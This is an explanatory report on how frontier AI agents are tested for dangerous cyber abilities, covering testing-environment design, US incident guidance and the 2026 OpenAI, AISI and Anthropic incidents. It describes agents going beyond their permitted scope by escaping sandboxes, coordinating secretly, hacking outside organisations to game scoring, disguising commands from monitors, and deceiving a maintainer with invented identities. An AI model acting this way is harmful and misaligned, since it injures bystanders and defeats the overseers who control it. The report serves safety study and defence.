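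Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting a team of outside evaluators with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. These are promises, and either company could narrow the terms or end the arrangement.

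An embedded AI evaluator can see as much as a government inspector but is there at the company's invitation. Inspectors at American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses are there by law, and their agencies can stop the work. Each nuclear plant has at least two inspectors, and slaughterhouses cannot process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present.

### Independence, confidentiality and security

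Outside evaluators who depend on a developer for future access may soften their findings, and those who work beside its staff for months may come to see things as the staff do. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them disclose conflicts of interest, and banning payments that depend on the result. Rotation is difficult because each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems, and few people are qualified to do the work.

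Developers worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival, as Reuters reported in October. An evaluator working in the building will overhear conversations and see screens unrelated to the review. The company can limit the risk by keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. Senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from certain banks they have supervised. With strict enough rules, evaluators could be a smaller risk than the company's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

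Security can even be a reason to have evaluators work on site. Giving them deep access remotely usually means sending passwords or other credentials over the internet, where an attacker could steal them. On site, the company controls the room, the computer and the network.

Developers also object that a frank report on their failings could become evidence against them in court. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. A competitor that refused to be examined would have no such report to hand over. This is a serious objection to voluntary reviews, but it would be much weaker if the law required every large developer to have one.

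Agreeing on what can be published is harder than agreeing on access. Under Amodei's proposal, a company could redact material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The commercial exception is broad, since news of a failed safeguard could drive away customers. Readers therefore need to know whether a redaction affects the conclusions. In its report on the four developers, METR stated that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions.

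METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions in the same way, which is the hardest of the pilot's terms to defend. Saying that a company has removed something important gives a rival almost nothing to copy. It might alert an attacker to a flaw, but the evaluators could wait to disclose the redaction until the company had fixed the flaw.

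## How is a testing environment for dangerous abilities built and run?

Testers build an environment that lets an agent attempt a dangerous task while confining the effects to machines they control. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, uses the term "testing harness" for the computers, controls, tools, monitoring and working procedures together. Monitoring and procedures matter because a locked-down machine gives limited protection if nobody watches it or knows how to switch it off.

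### The parts of the environment

The task specifies what the agent must do and which machines it may attack. It also limits the agent's time or computing power, and AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable an agent appears. Software can score the result automatically, for example by checking whether the agent returned the right secret string in the hacking exercise. But a correct string doesn't show how the agent got it, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore also read transcripts of what the agent wrote and did.

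AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes guidance, agreed by a network of government institutes, that testers should define what they want to learn before choosing a test and keep settings and scoring criteria comparable. The wording of a task can also affect people outside the test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that in a test by the security firm Irregular, the model attacked a real website that had the same name as the invented target.

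The agent's tools usually include a command line, a programming language and programs for scanning networks. A capable agent can fail because it lacks a tool, but each extra tool gives it another way to do damage. The Australian guidance recommends threat modelling, which here means working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access.

The model only produces text. Other software carries out its commands, often on a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a separate computer. The virtual machine protects the testers' own files and systems, and the testers can delete it afterwards. In March 2026 AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests for whether agents can break out of their sandboxes.

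To protect everyone else, testers can block all outside connections or allow only an approved list, with traffic passing through a gateway that they monitor. They also have to examine the connections that keep the test running. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI cut many connections but kept some to services for measurements, logging and authentication. It then set AI agents to look for weaknesses, and they gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one of those services, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports.

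Testers give an agent short-lived credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other services. These credentials open only what the task requires, and testers can cancel them quickly. These precautions matter most after something has gone wrong. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent that can reach several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

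Logs let testers reconstruct a run, which they can't always do by repeating it because an AI system may behave differently the second time. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 past cybersecurity runs and found three incidents. The agent must not be able to alter the logs, because testers would then have no independent record of what it did.

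Live monitoring can prevent harm during a test. Anthropic uses a classifier, a program that labels actions acceptable or suspicious, to detect attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Testers also commonly use one AI agent to monitor another, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

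A monitor needs a way to stop the run. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, the run continued for more than two hours after the alert. The Australian guidance tells testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns and make sure operators can isolate a system.

The last step is to clean up, which takes more than deleting the virtual machine because the agent may have left things elsewhere. Testers also have to cancel credentials and look for accounts, files or messages outside the machine. In AISI's July 2026 tests, one agent left instructions and account details that later agents found and reused. Such leftovers can put outsiders at risk. They can also spoil results, because later agents no longer start from the same position as the first.

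Testers should still tell the agent what is off limits. But the Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's own safeguards, which testers have often deliberately weakened.

### Realism and isolation

Testers can make most hacking tests safer by removing whatever could cause harm, but then they learn less about what a criminal could do with the model.

Internet access is the clearest example of a feature that makes a test both more informative and more dangerous. Real attackers look up documentation and download tools, so an agent without internet access may fail at something it could do for a criminal. With access, it can also reach strangers' computers. Using real software involves a similar tradeoff. Breaking into a program used by thousands of companies is stronger evidence of ability than breaking into a toy version, but the agent's method may work against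 those companies too. Weakening the safeguards also makes the test more informative, but it removes one of the things that might have stopped the model from attacking the wrong target.

Combining reduced safeguards with internet access is more dangerous than either choice alone. A model with reduced safeguards can't attack outsiders from a properly sealed network, and an ordinary model with internet access may refuse to attack anyone. In its July tests, AISI gave agents live internet access and switched off the filters meant to prevent cyber misuse. It chose these conditions to measure what the models could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards.

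Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte del experimento* summarises Ava Callegari's argument against both total isolation and unrestricted access. She accepts that an overly closed test can hide important abilities, but argues that the need for realism doesn't entitle testers to experiment on other people's systems or contact people who don't know about the test. This second point is hard to answer, because a stranger whose computer an agent attacks hasn't agreed to take part, unlike the forecasters and emergency managers who join a weather trial.

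The realism a test needs depends on what the testers will do with the result. In a paper that AISI cites in its account of the international guidance, France's AI evaluation institute recommends asking which results would change the next step. If an agent has crossed a capability threshold on a sealed network, opening the connection may add danger without affecting the decision, but if the agent has failed there, more realistic conditions could still change the conclusion.

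### One exercise on three networks

Suppose testers want to know whether a model with reduced safeguards can find a secret string in a fictional company's network. They could run the same exercise with open internet access, with access to a short list of approved sites, or offline with simulated services.

| Network | What testers can measure | Main doubt about the result | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
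| Open internet | Attacks using almost anything a criminal could find online | The agent may find a published solution, and the web changes between runs | Anyone the agent can reach |
| Approved sites | Attacks using tools and documents the testers selected | The list may leave out something the agent needed | The sites' operators, and their users if the agent can post or upload |
| Offline, with simulated services | Attacks using supplied tools, and behaviour towards simulated bystanders | The imitation may be too crude, or the agent may recognise it as artificial | Nobody outside, as long as the boundary holds |

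Suppose the agent succeeds in 12 of 20 runs with open internet, 9 of 20 with approved sites and 6 of 20 offline, but the transcripts show that it copied a published solution in four of the 12 successful open-internet runs. That leaves eight successes against six offline, a difference that could easily be chance with so few runs. The results therefore don't show that internet access doubles the agent's ability.

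The agent's six offline successes prove that it can do the task with the tools supplied. If the threshold concerns that ability, the testers have their answer without putting anyone at risk. If the agent had failed all 20 offline runs, they would not know whether it lacked the skill or needed a tool that the simulation left out.

Even the open version would differ from a real crime. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. For example, the invented company has no security staff to notice the intrusion and respond unless the testers simulate them.

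AISI's July exercise gives a rough idea of the risk of testing with open internet access. AISI ran one evaluation 122 times across seven models to compare an old cyber range (a controlled network that imitates a real one) with a new one, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In 10 runs, or about 8%, an agent acted against real targets outside the test. If every run carried that risk independently, 20 runs would have about an 82% chance of affecting at least one outside target (1 − (112/122)^20). The true figure depends heavily on the model, because all the actions came from two of the seven.

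AISI later used a simulation to test GPT-6 Astra for unauthorised supply-chain attacks, so it could study how the agent treated bystanders without putting real ones at risk. Evaluators can therefore look for this kind of behaviour without using the open internet.

An offline test depends on the environment actually being offline. In incidents that Anthropic found in its past runs, the prompt stated that Claude models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. According to Help Net Security, the models initially mistook real systems for part of the exercise. A test with an undetected internet connection can be more dangerous than an openly connected one, because the instructions describe the agent's targets as fictional and staff may not be looking for activity outside the test environment.

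Callegari proposes starting with simulated networks and moving to approved destinations with decoy data. Testers would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for certain actions. In this exercise, they would usually run the offline version first and stop if the results answered the question. This approach takes time, which outside testers often lack, and somebody has to build and maintain the simulations.

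### AISI's changes of October 2026

In runs that began on 25 July, AISI used virtual machines to isolate the agents from its other computers, but these did not protect people on the internet. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that nobody monitored the runs live and that the agents' instructions did not rule out using the internet. Three days after the runs began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

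AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before restarting them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI had made all three, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

First, AISI tightened controls on internet access, which it had originally provided to give agents the tools a real attacker would have. Muncaster reports that one lesson AISI drew was that testers should have to justify giving agents such access. The second change was to monitor evaluations as they run. Had AISI done this in July, it might have caught the first action against an outsider without waiting for a security alert. Third, it reassessed the design of the tests as well as the environments around them. A task can encourage an agent to look for help outside, so stronger barriers alone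 may not remove the whole cause.

AISI also worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation activity. It described the completed changes as the first phase of continuing work.

Anthropic restarted outside cyber testing on 31 August. It now requires outside organisations that test models with reduced cyber safeguards to use isolated systems without internet access by default, according to Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. Testers must check that the systems are secure before starting and watch the model throughout. OpenAI set a stricter rule for training, announcing on 23 October that it would train its most capable models with no internet access until it considered its safeguards adequate. A complete ban suits training better than some capability tests, because testers may need to know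 what internet access adds to a model's abilities.

### The American definition of an incident

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The agencies were NIST, through its testing centre CAISSI; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. According to ExecutiveGov, an executive order tells federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the title does not imply that the systems surpass people.

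The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA particularly mentioned unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA.

It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit, that serve to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The National Law Review notes that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is usually defined as one that targets a computer system or its information.

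If a thief steals a model's weights, the developer has had a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident. If an agent leaves its exercise and breaks into a real company without instructions to do so, the tester has had a control incident and the company has had a cybersecurity incident. An agent that tries to leave but is stopped by a barrier may have caused a "near-miss", an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. Control incidents can also happen outside computer security, for example when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or contacts an outsider without permission.

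Because the definition includes the word "implicit", an operator can't avoid it by failing to write down an obvious rule. AISI's agents, for example, had no instruction against using the internet, but any reasonable tester would have expected them not to attack strangers.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a web page (a prompt injection) counts as instructed, so that alone isn't a control incident. The definition separates agents that depart from their task on their own from agents that somebody has hijacked, because the two problems need different fixes. The distinction is less useful to a company under attack, which may be unable to tell which kind of agent it faces.

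### The ten practices

The agencies group the practices into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls<br>2. Prepare people and procedures | Minimal access, single-use machines, approved connections, drills and outside auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors | Checks on the model, harness, machine and network, with logs the agent can't change |
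| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit or shut down the activity | Saved weights and logs, automatic shutdown, and a pause for similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Rebuilding from trusted copies and checking every safeguard |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly | Warnings to victims, legally required reports, and early publication where appropriate |

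In the first stage, the organisation should expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their environment. It should assess the risks before work begins, and senior leaders should be satisfied that they are acceptable. One assessment can cover several runs, which makes the advice practical for an organisation that runs thousands, but the assessment could become outdated if the model or its tools change between runs.

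The agencies recommend using AI systems as well as people to look for weaknesses in the controls, much as OpenAI did. They add that testers should use AI for this only where it could not harm critical systems by acting outside its task. Otherwise, the test could cause the accident the controls are meant to prevent.

The document suggests detecting violations with canaries, which are decoys that no agent should have reason to touch. An alarm from one can reveal that an agent has exceeded its limits even if the main monitor missed it. The agencies also warn that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it, so testers should try to defeat their own monitors before relying on them.

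After an incident, investigators should have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. They should also look for similar agents that took part or had the same weakness. Before restarting, they can replay the recorded actions against the new controls to check that the controls would have caught them. Passing the replay shows that the organisation has dealt with the last incident, but the next agent may do something different.

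Recovery is harder if the incident happened during training, because training strengthens the behaviour it rewards. A careless repair could teach the model to repeat the fault or make the fault harder to detect. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", which means designing the repair to avoid both.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues that the practices neglect outside organisations that agents have attacked, and that the recommended monitoring leaves out identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. The first criticism is only partly fair. Practice 8 tells testers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them, but this helps victims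 only after the tester has discovered the incident. The second criticism is stronger, because a record kept by the service that an agent enters can provide evidence independent of the tester's logs. The agencies do partly address identity, since they recommend limiting access and cancelling credentials that an agent has used.

### What is advice and what binds

All ten practices are voluntary, and the document expressly does not give legal guidance. However, if an agent breaks into someone's computer, existing law may require the organisation to report it, for example to CISA. Under Practice 9, organisations should meet those duties first and are then invited to share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. The invitation matters most for near-misses, which organisations may have no legal duty to report.

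The Vanguard USA reports that a bill in the US Senate would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide, SP 800-61. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

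The document's advice is voluntary and no court is bound to follow it, but it could still acquire legal weight. Frances Green, a lawyer who contributes to NIST's AI consortium, predicts in the National Law Review that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether an organisation acted reasonably. She expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits.

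Contracts are a quicker way to make such advice binding. A developer can refuse to supply a model with reduced safeguards unless the tester accepts its conditions, as Anthropic now does. Clients can also make demands, and SC Media's commentary proposes that they should be able to ask, months after a test, whether a newly discovered fault affected it. To answer, the tester would need a record of which version of the environment was used, how it was configured and who approved it.

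## What happened when AI agents acted outside their tests in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, agents in an AISI test tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during earlier tests. The testers had made mistakes in every case, but some of the agents also carried on after writing in their reasoning that their targets might be real or outside the task.

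### The sandbox at OpenAI

The test that led to the break-in, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack, which it proves by returning a secret string. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company ran the test without the filters that normally block such work. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model took part in the break-in. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release, did most of the damage.

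Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact the others. Because agents often need ordinary software packages, OpenAI let them download these from Artifactory, a storage service it hosted on its own network. OpenAI meant this as a precaution, to avoid letting agents download packages directly from public sites. But Artifactory itself had internet access, which it needed to fetch packages. Many agents also shared the same login, so one agent could leave files there for another to find.

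### Warnings from May to July

Agents began misusing Artifactory during training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, failed, and left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing file and left a note asking other agents for it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI counts this as the first message. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had found a way to make Artifactory fetch web pages.

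OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The warning did not lead to a wider response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
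| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed the night before, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | They took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it and told its maker about the flaw, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests connected with Artifactory | They began the investigation that led to Hugging Face |

The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, because responders had already found the message board and the route through Artifactory. The on-call staff's decision is partly understandable, since a hacking test sets off security alarms even when it goes to plan, but these agents were scanning OpenAI's own network instead of attacking the software in their tasks.

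According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although other staff had come across it twice. The leaders dealt with the flaw in Artifactory, and the rebuild erased the agents' messages only as a side effect. Agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed signs. The dates also support the reading in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), but a better response would have dealt with the agents' behaviour only after it had begun.

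### The break-in at Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with a scientist from Redwood Research, reconstructs the next few days. On 8 July, OpenAI started ExploitGym runs with tens of thousands of agents. Some of them looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents' activity in Artifactory, and set up a new message board that evening. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

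On 10 July, an agent found 14 sets of working Hugging Face login details exposed online and posted them on the board. The next day, agents combined these with previously unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They took passwords and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code. About 700 agents joined the attack. One agent had also taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for reaching other systems.

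The attack faded on 12 July without anyone at OpenAI stopping it. Many of the runs ended that day, including those of the main coordinators, and the agents had found little at Hugging Face that helped them. METR does not know why so many runs ended at about the same time.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software alerted staff to agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

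OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. It had found the cause nine days after the first break-in, by following up an alert about something else. The search could have taken longer if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone that week.

### What the agents were trying to do

According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. METR found that the agents looking for ways to cheat had usually received impossible tasks, in which the named flaw could not be used to carry out the attack. ExploitGym contained these tasks by accident, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is usable.

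Within hours of starting the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the secret string for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the string. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for answers, although the company's shorter account also describes the confusion about scoring. OpenAI's version of the scoring software didn't check how strings were obtained. The agents could have submitted the strings they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

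In Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is consistent with METR's findings, but the agents still took the company's passwords, so any good intentions they had towards its servers, if agents can have intentions, made little difference to the company.

Redwood Research, which published the same investigation, reports that 533 agents were active on the board during the main part of the attack and that more than 90% of them soon joined the attack. Their reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their task but thought it would help the group find a way to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an exchange in which one agent held back because Hugging Face was not its assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the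 first treated this as authorisation. A few agents refused to join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI decided which events the outside investigators could examine. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, and the company's investigation and repairs. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' behaviour more closely than the decisions to let testing continue. The agents had also practised disguising their commands, and METR found small disguised passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

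### AISI's test in July

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything to reach it. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model restricted to approved organisations, took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

The agents were assigned to break into a simulated network. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained malicious code.

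The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which kept it from doing damage. AISI found no real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It also admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

The data transfers that alerted AISI's security team on 28 July came from an agent using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

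Some of the instructions were also wrong, and in a number of runs they led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. These runs resemble OpenAI's impossible tasks. But the wrong instructions can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

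Anthropic found its cases by searching old records and disclosed them on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the cases involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the tests went back to April. The instructions for these tests wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

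There were three incidents in the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. That rate may understate the risk, because a model can attack an outsider only if it has a connection. The rate among runs that could reach the internet would be more useful.

Meta and Google had cases involving the security firm Irregular. In a test by Irregular, a model attacked a real website that had the same name as the fictional target. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari groups the case of Meta's model Muse Spark with others that exposed weak test environments and access controls. Irregular planned to publish a white paper after further study, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. By October, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also disclosed undesired behaviour by its agents,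 according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

The shared name in Irregular's test is a clear fault in the task, because an agent could attack the wrong website while following its instructions. Such an attack does not by itself show misaligned behaviour. To judge that, one would need to know what the agent had seen before it attacked and whether it continued after finding signs that the website was real.

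### The three best-documented cases compared

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | Separate sandboxes, with packages from a shared internal service | Virtual machines that protected AISI's other computers | A simulated exercise without internet access |
| Planned internet access | No direct access | Yes | No, but a configuration error provided it |
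| Who noticed | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its agents | AISI's security team | Anthropic, in a review of past runs |
| Delay | Nine days from the first break-in | About three days, then an hour to contain it | Up to several months |
| Harm | Stolen passwords, private data and code | Strangers deceived and pressured, with no lasting harm found | Three organisations breached |
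| Response | Stopped ExploitGym, shut down the research model and redesigned its sandboxes | Stopped the runs, told those affected and redesigned its tests | Paused outside cyber tests, then required isolated systems by default |

The testers who kept the internet open were the first to notice activity outside the test. AISI's agents used a conspicuous anonymity service, while OpenAI's agents sent requests through a service meant to fetch things from the internet. Anthropic had told its models that they were offline, so its staff may have had little reason to look for such activity.

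In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, an alert came within minutes, which suggests that detection had improved, but staff still took more than two hours to stop the run.

### Was OpenAI's test or its model at fault?

Accounts of these incidents differ on how much to blame the tests and how much to blame the models. A test is faulty if, for example, its tasks are broken, it lets the model get out, or nobody monitors it. Misaligned behaviour is most troubling when the information available to the model was enough to show that the behaviour was wrong. Comparing the same model in different tests, or different models in the same test, helps show how much each contributed.

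After the break-in, OpenAI made the first kind of comparison by running ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software that it gives to customers. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a better set-up would have prevented many of the attacks, and that the models would often go out of bounds with only the simpler instructions used in research.

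Some agents refused to attack Hugging Face, even though they used the same message board and package service as those that joined in. The agents' tasks and earlier conversations differed, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the refusals show that the set-up did not force agents to attack, which counts against blaming it alone.

Faults in training probably contributed to the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without access to the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a high score, which reinforced that approach. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also increased. A badly built training task can therefore make a model more likely to exploit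 flaws in later tests.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI judged the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. The evidence supports that judgement better than it does OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Two weeks later, AISI's agents also faced tasks that seemed to have no permitted solution, kept trying, and left notes that other agents used. Most of those agents ran on another company's model.

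OpenAI says the monitors it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at spotting this behaviour, so they may do worse with behaviour nobody has seen before. An alert would also have helped only if staff had stopped the test, which they did not do on 27 June.

### What AISI learned from replaying the attack

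In AISI's original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. This suggests that the models differ, but the comparison is less exact because the faulty instructions affected only some runs. In October, AISI published a more controlled study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

When an agent works on a long task, software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue. Another program simulated the internet's responses, so the replay could not affect anyone. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same information and asked whether the attack would be harmful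 and out of scope.

After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every replay, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

An explicit ban reduced the share of replays with attacks from 100% to 12%, while evidence that a real person would suffer had made no visible difference. These results support both explanations. AISI could have prevented much of the behaviour by clearly stating the limit, which its original instructions did not do. The model also has a problem, because it needed to be told not to attack a stranger even after correctly answering a question about doing so.

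Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by claiming that the target was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the project's maintainer was an AI agent, even though human programmers use such files too. Every error of this kind that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", in which the model wrongly concludes that its chosen approach is acceptable.

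Other models had similar faults. In one comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question, and it was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The replays also began with an attack already under way, so they are better evidence of whether a model would continue an attack than of whether it would start one.

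Kumari reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Because the other models faced similar conditions, it is hard to attribute the attack to AISI's test alone. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

Newer Anthropic models did better in AISI's study, and one, Opus 5.5, never attacked in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from training or from the models noticing that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness of testing may explain part of the improvement. They also gave METR the transcripts for an independent review.

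This incident is difficult to study in a simulation because a model that called the maintainer simulated was wrong in July but right in the replay. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. They still recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, since Mythos 5 had also called real people simulated.

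### How far each explanation goes in Anthropic's cases

The case for blaming the test set-up is strongest for Anthropic's three breaches, because even a well-behaved model might have taken the first steps against a real company if it had been told in its instructions that it was offline.

Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic also found motivated reasoning by Mythos 5 in its own earlier incident. The reasoning made the model's actions look justified, and Anthropic concluded that a monitor it used to review past runs would probably have missed the actions. In the separate AISI incident, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express. Still, a company that relies on reading a model's reasoning has to allow for reasoning that wrongly justifies the model's actions.

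A properly sealed network would have protected outsiders in all three cases, whatever the models did. Without one, outsiders would still have been safe from OpenAI's and AISI's agents if those agents had respected the limits of their tasks, but a model that did so might still have made the first mistake in Anthropic's tests. Faults in the tests explain how the agents could reach strangers in every case, but not why OpenAI's agents carried on after recognising that Hugging Face was outside their task, or why Mythos 5 invented people to deceive a maintainer.

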